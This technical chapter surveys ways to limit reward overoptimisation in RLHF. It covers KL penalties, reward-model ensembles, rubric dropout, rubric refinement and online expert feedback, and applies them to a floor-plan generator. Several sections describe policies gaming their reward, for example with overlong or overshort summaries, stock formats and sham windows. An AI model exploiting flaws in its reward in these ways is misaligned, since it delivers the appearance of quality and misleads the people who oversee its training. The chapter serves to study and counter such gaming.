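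The penalty holds the policy back whether or not the reward is right. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and that engineers want the policy to move when they can be confident that the new outputs are better. In the earlier example with three plans, no value of β raises mean expert quality above about 6.87, because the policy cannot move towards plan A without also moving towards the overrated plan C. If the reward model gave plan C its correct score of 2, mean quality at β = 1 would be 7.81. A KL penalty also gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors, although a score with a limited range rules those out.

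Early stopping needs a trusted score to show when to stop, and the stopping point from one run may not apply to the next. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, found that the point where decline began varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random seed. They also found the damage difficult to undo with further training, so a team should keep its earlier checkpoints. When there are several scores, constrained reinforcement learning can hold each one at its own limit, but someone still has to find those limits.

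### Using several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores a fixed rule combines. If one model overrates a bad plan by accident, the others may not. Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of $k$ models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$\bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i - \bar R)^2$$

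The table applies them to three invented plans, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Plan | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average plan, scored consistently | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Poor plan that one model overrates | 9, 4, 4, 3, 5 | 5 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Poor plan that every model overrates | 9, 9, 8, 9, 9 | 8.8 | 8 | 8.7 |

The minimum and the penalty both catch the mistake of a single model. No rule catches the mistake that all five share.

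Coste and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models, trained on the same preferences with different random seeds. When they used best-of-n sampling with the ensemble's minimum or penalised mean, the reference score did not decline up to 12,500 draws (about 8.4 nats), even with a quarter of the labels wrong. The final reference score was up to about 75 per cent higher than the average for single reward models. With the plain mean, the reference score did decline when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of the weight that single models needed. This penalty did not noticeably reduce performance.

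The experimental setup favoured ensembles in two ways. The wrong labels were random, whereas real experts can share a bias. The reference model also supplied the training labels, so the experiment could not test what happens when the labels leave out a quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences to study where reward models' errors come from. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of a given size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But two reward models from different pretraining runs chose a different best summary out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, including about outputs that models from other runs rated much lower.

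Ensembles of reward models that differed in pretraining worked better than ensembles of models that differed in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chat assistants overused stock formats. Every reward model in the ensemble gave these features high scores. The policies were evaluated mainly with other models, a larger reward model trained on the same data and a separate language model.

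The two studies disagree about the minimum, which Eisenstein and colleagues found worse overall than their other rules. They also identified a problem caused by the arbitrary zero of a Bradley–Terry score. One model may score every plan for a site three points lower than the others do, and the minimum will then nearly always be that model's score. They prevented this by adding to the loss a small term that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

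Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error. Suppose each of $J$ models scores a plan at its true quality plus a shared error $c$ and an independent error $u_j$ of its own. The error in their mean has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

while their expected disagreement, meaning the average squared distance from the mean score, is

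$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The second formula does not include the shared error. If five models' own errors have variance 0.1 and their shared error has variance 1, the disagreement is only 0.08, but the mean's error has variance 1.02. If there is no shared error and the models' own errors have variance 1, the disagreement is ten times as large, at 0.8, but the mean's error has a variance of only 0.2.

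Choosing the highest-scoring draw then magnifies the error that remains after averaging. If the errors are normally distributed and the error in the models' mean score has variance $v$, the chosen draw out of $K$ will be overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, leaving aside any constant offset for the brief. If $K = 64$, each model's own error has variance 1 and the error they share has variance 0.25, the bound is 3.22 points for one model, 1.93 for five and 1.44 for an unlimited number. Most of the possible reduction comes from the first few models, so adding more is a poor use of money.

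Only a judgement from outside the ensemble can reveal the error its models share, and a single architect's rating is noisy. When the team subtracts the same rating from every model's score, the architect's error looks like an error that all the models share. To solve this, Afrin and Shihab measure the errors against two independent judges and take the covariance between the two sets. If the true variance is 0.45 and each architect's noise has variance 1.5, using one architect gives an estimate of 1.95, but the covariance gives 0.45. This method does not remove a bias that both architects hold.

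Full ensembles take a lot of computation because several models must score every output. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions that need less, such as one shared network with several output layers, small trainable additions to a shared network (LoRA), or a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. According to the work it reviews, LoRA ensembles resist reward hacking better than ensembles that differ only in their output layers, which fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding about shared pretraining. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a single model that predicts a distribution of possible rewards and derives the training reward from it.

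For floor plans, the best ensemble would probably combine reward models built on different base networks and trained on ratings from different groups of architects. But if none of the groups had rated daylight, every model could still give a high score to a plan with dark bedrooms.

### Varying the criteria at each step

When the reward is a rubric, *Rubric Dropout* offers some of an ensemble's variety without extra scoring. At each training step, the method leaves out a random share of the criteria and computes the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, so comparisons between them stay fair. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

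The idea is to make it harder for the policy to profit from one easily satisfied criterion. Suppose an answer's lead over the average answer is $a_k$ points on criterion $k$, and the method drops each criterion with probability $f$. The lead that remains has mean and variance

$$(1-f)\sum_k a_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2$$

With $f = 0.5$, a six-point lead on one criterion and a one-point lead on each of six criteria both shrink to three points on average. But the standard deviation is 3.0 for the narrow lead and 1.2 for the broad one, so the training signal is steadier for broad improvement. The paper presents this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of its results.

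The experiments trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to questions from two other benchmarks, and its grades served as the reference score. Without dropout, the reference score of the largest model trained on the medical rubrics peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers rose to 72 per cent. The table gives averages for steps 400 to 600. The gap is the verifier's score minus the reference score, in percentage points.

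| Field and policy size | Reference score: no dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Gap: no dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 37.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
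| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 48.1 | 45.2 | 43.9 |

Dropout narrowed the gap for every policy except the smallest medical one, where the gap widened slightly. In most cases, though, the remaining gap was much larger than the reduction.

Dropout barely changed the peak reference scores, but it slowed the decline after the peak. In medicine, the largest policy peaked at 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped. In science, the largest policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Dropout is therefore more useful to a team that has to guess when to stop training than to one that can find the peak with expert ratings, which gains little from it.

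Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too few remained to cover the important qualities. Duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria both reward a tidy summary, dropping each with probability 0.5 removes that reward only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most, did worse than the ordinary rubric. Other schemes that favour variable scores may have the same problem.

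Almost all of these results come from single training runs, and both judges were models. The method would also need a long checklist of architectural criteria, because a reward built only from functionality and circulation has too few criteria to drop any. Even with a long checklist, a criterion about escape routes should never be dropped.

### Getting the top of the scale right

Dropout does not change the criteria. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the criteria for judging the best outputs, where they argue errors matter most.

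They put true quality on a scale from 0 to 1, so that an output of quality 0.8 is better than 80 per cent of the starting policy's outputs. The proxy can put outputs in the wrong order, but its scores must still be spread evenly from 0 to 1. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of the output with proxy score $u$. Under the ideal exponential solution, the KL divergence then depends only on $\beta$, and the trained policy's mean true quality is a weighted average of $q$:

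$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,q(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

The weight $w(u)$ is far larger for outputs with high proxy scores, so errors there do the most damage.

To test this, the researchers reversed the proxy's ranking of only the best or only the worst outputs. The table shows some cases calculated from the formula. The starting policy's mean quality is 0.50.

| Proxy | Mean quality at 0.65 nats | At 1.30 nats | At 3.61 nats |
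|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Worst half in reverse order | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Best half in reverse order | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

A proxy that misranks bad and terrible outputs does almost no harm, but one that reverses the ranking of the best half of outputs loses nearly all of the gain as optimisation pressure grows.

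Because the weight in the formula depends on the proxy score, the reward model has to be accurate about the best outputs and also avoid giving bad outputs top scores. In the test with the worst half reversed, poor outputs traded places only with each other, so none of them reached the top. In the earlier example, Plan C was the worst plan but had the highest score, and it ruined the policy.

The researchers' method refines a rubric by comparing strong answers. GPT-4.1 first writes criteria from the prompt alone. The method then scores a pool of answers from other models and selects the top two. GPT-4.1 identifies what distinguishes them and turns the difference into new or sharper criteria, and the process repeats. In one medical case, two good answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

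They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base against rubrics from different versions of this process. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. It also shows the medical policy's score on HealthBench. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse set came from a wider group of strong models.

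| Rubric | General prompts, wins (%) | Medicine, wins (%) | HealthBench | Finance, wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 0.300 | 37.2 |
| One good pair compared | 33.5 | 22.4 | 0.291 | 39.1 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 0.316 | 42.2 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 0.335 | 48.9 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 0.351 | 49.6 |

Imitating great answers without any rubric gave 25.8 per cent in medicine. This was better than using the original rubric or the one refined with a good pair, but worse than using the rubrics refined with great pairs.

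The rubrics improved most on pairs of strong answers, as the theory predicts. Agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences on these pairs rose from 40.3 to 47.9 per cent between the first and last rows, compared with a rise from 66.2 to 69.8 per cent on pairs of weaker answers. These figures count ties as wrong, so a result below 50 per cent does not mean worse than guessing. In longer runs in medicine and finance, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics also declined, but much later.

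GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and judged the wins, so some of the gain may reflect its own preferences. HealthBench is a better check because physicians wrote its criteria, though a model applied them.

The team could use the same procedure with architects. It would show them two plans that the current reward scores highly and ask which is better and why, instead of asking for a list of everything a good plan needs. If one plan has dark bedrooms, the architects will probably mention daylight. But the comparisons happen before training, so they cannot reveal a fault that appears only in the trained generator's plans.

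### Correcting the reward during training

Ye and Benton dealt with this divergence by collecting feedback on the policy's own outputs as it changed. They trained the policy against a proxy until the expert's score dropped, collected written feedback on new outputs, updated the proxy, and continued training. Their "expert" was a large language model and the proxy was a weaker one, so the study shows how a weak judge can learn from a strong one but doesn't test how well either would learn from people.

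In the first of two tasks, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued each story and scored it out of 100. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both tasks, the proxy was the same model as the policy.

To set a ceiling, Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They report the results of other methods as a percentage of this gain. Training against the uncorrected proxy recovered 8 per cent for stories and 39 per cent for research plans. These figures include early stopping. They checked the expert's score every 50 to 100 steps and used the last checkpoint before it fell.

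One way to correct the proxy was to change its instructions. The researchers gave a strong model the expert's critiques of ten outputs, and it wrote a grading rubric for the proxy. They generated 10 to 20 rubrics this way and averaged the proxy's scores under the best three. After every 50 training steps, they collected 100 expert scores and wrote new rubrics if the average had dropped significantly.

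The other way was to fine-tune the proxy on the expert's critiques and scores. This needed a large first batch of feedback, because fine-tuning on a few examples made the proxy worse. These runs collected new feedback at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps, rather than when the expert's score dropped.

| Task and method | Expert samples, compared with direct training | Share of the gain recovered (%) |
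|---|---|---|
| Stories, new rubrics | About 50 times fewer | Up to 35 |
| Stories, fine-tuning in small batches | Up to 20 times fewer | About 80 |
| Stories, fine-tuning in large batches | 3 times fewer | 100 |
| Research plans, new rubrics | About 30 times fewer | About 35 |
| Research plans, fine-tuning | 10 times fewer | 100 |

New rubrics took few resources to produce but stopped helping after the first correction. For research plans, they did no better than the uncorrected proxy. Fine-tuning was much more effective.

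A further experiment shows why the feedback has to be fresh. Ye and Benton trained new story-writing policies from the start against the fine-tuned proxies from successive rounds. The proxies from the second and third rounds could recover the full gain, but the first-round proxy, which had seen only the untrained policy's stories, could not. The later proxies had learned from outputs that only a trained policy would produce, and architects' ratings of existing plans cannot cover such outputs.

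The written feedback also mattered. When a proxy was trained only to predict the expert's numerical scores, overoptimisation began within 200 steps after every update, even with as much data as the large batches. A proxy trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both. Some of the difference may come from how the proxies scored, because the score-only proxy gave a number immediately, while the others wrote a critique first. Still, a team that collects only ratings from its architects is probably failing to use much of their knowledge.

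To choose between proxies, Ye and Benton used advantage correlation. An output's advantage is its score minus the average score for the same prompt. If $A_{\text{exp}}$ and $A_{\text{pr}}$ are its advantages under the expert and the proxy, the measure is

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\text{exp}}A_{\text{pr}} \mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\text{exp}} \mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\text{pr}} \mid x]}\right]$$

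which is the correlation within each prompt, averaged over prompts. An ordinary correlation can be very misleading here. Suppose architects give three plans for an easy site 8, 7 and 6 and three plans for a difficult site 4, 3 and 2. The proxy gives the same plans 7, 8 and 9, then 3, 4 and 5. Across all six plans the correlation is 0.71, because both sets of scores reflect the difficulty of the site. Within each site it is −1. Training compares plans for the same site, so this proxy would reward the worst ones.

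Among proxies made in similar ways, those with a higher advantage correlation usually gave better results. But the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive, and forecasts based on the correlation between the two scores were generally too optimistic. Ye and Benton suggest this is because quality can collapse suddenly, for example when stories become incoherent or far too long. The correlation also fell during training, and measuring it took about 1,000 expert scores, so it is more useful for comparing proxies than for replacing checks on the policy.

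The expert model's scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points out of 100. Architects may disagree much more, and they are much slower. The smallest fine-tuning setup for stories used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more at each update. At ten minutes per critique, that would take architects 500 hours at the start and 250 hours per update. That is a lot of work, but ArchiMetricsNet took about 120,000 individual expert assessments, none of which were of the trained generator's plans. Using part of such a large number of assessments for plans from later checkpoints seems worthwhile. Ye and Benton ran only one or two seeds of each method, so the exact savings are uncertain.

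### Taking checkable requirements out of the judged score

Looking for faults that a program can find wastes architects' time, and most of the faults they noted in FloorPlan-LLaMa's plans are of this kind. If a program checks room connections, minimum areas, corridor widths and escape distances, the reward model only has to judge plans that pass, and the policy cannot gain by producing failing plans that the reward model would overrate.

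In the example with three plans, suppose plan C's fault is a blocked escape route. If a check excludes plan C, mean expert quality at β = 0.5 rises from 3.86 to 7.99. Strong optimisation pressure is then useful, although the reward model still overrates plan C as much as before.

Haddad and Seibel (2026), in *Codified collaboration*, show how effective exact rules can be in engineering design. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to diagram a product, such as a coffee grinder, as functions joined by flows of material, energy and information. The diagrams must follow fixed rules. For instance, an "add" function must have two inputs and one output, and every part must connect to the whole. A program checked each diagram against the rules and supplied the reward. After 250 training steps, the share of error-free diagrams for 50 test products had risen from 4 to 100 per cent. A model trained by imitation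 on 257 correct examples reached 52 per cent.

Twelve people with graduate-level training in engineering design then rated diagrams for ten products without knowing their source. They found the rule-trained model's diagrams more logically coherent than the imitation-trained model's, but the rule-trained model's diagrams were also less varied in structure. Haddad and Seibel argue that a correct program leaves no scoring errors to exploit, and that the remaining risk is incomplete coverage. Their own reward illustrates this risk because it gives a bonus for more functions and connections, even though a larger diagram is not necessarily better.

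Architectural rules can also diverge from expert judgement. A policy can satisfy a rule that every bedroom needs a window by adding one that looks out onto a wall. Checking daylight levels would be better, though it takes longer to compute.

Some rules also turn a matter of judgement into a number. In *Research on Establishing Approach of Intuitive Generative System based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Wang and Tang trained a system to place simple building volumes on city sites. The system gains reward for lining up the building with nearby roads. It loses reward if the building crosses the site boundary, if one part is more than about three times as large as another, or if the height does not suit the neighbouring buildings. After about 220,000 training steps, it could place a volume in under a second. No architects rated the results, so the study shows only that the system learned its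 rules.

A program should check whether a design stays within the site boundary, because the boundary is a legal fact. Whether a building should match its neighbours' height is often a question of design, and a fixed rule would penalise good towers along with bad ones. Architects should judge the height unless planning law sets it.
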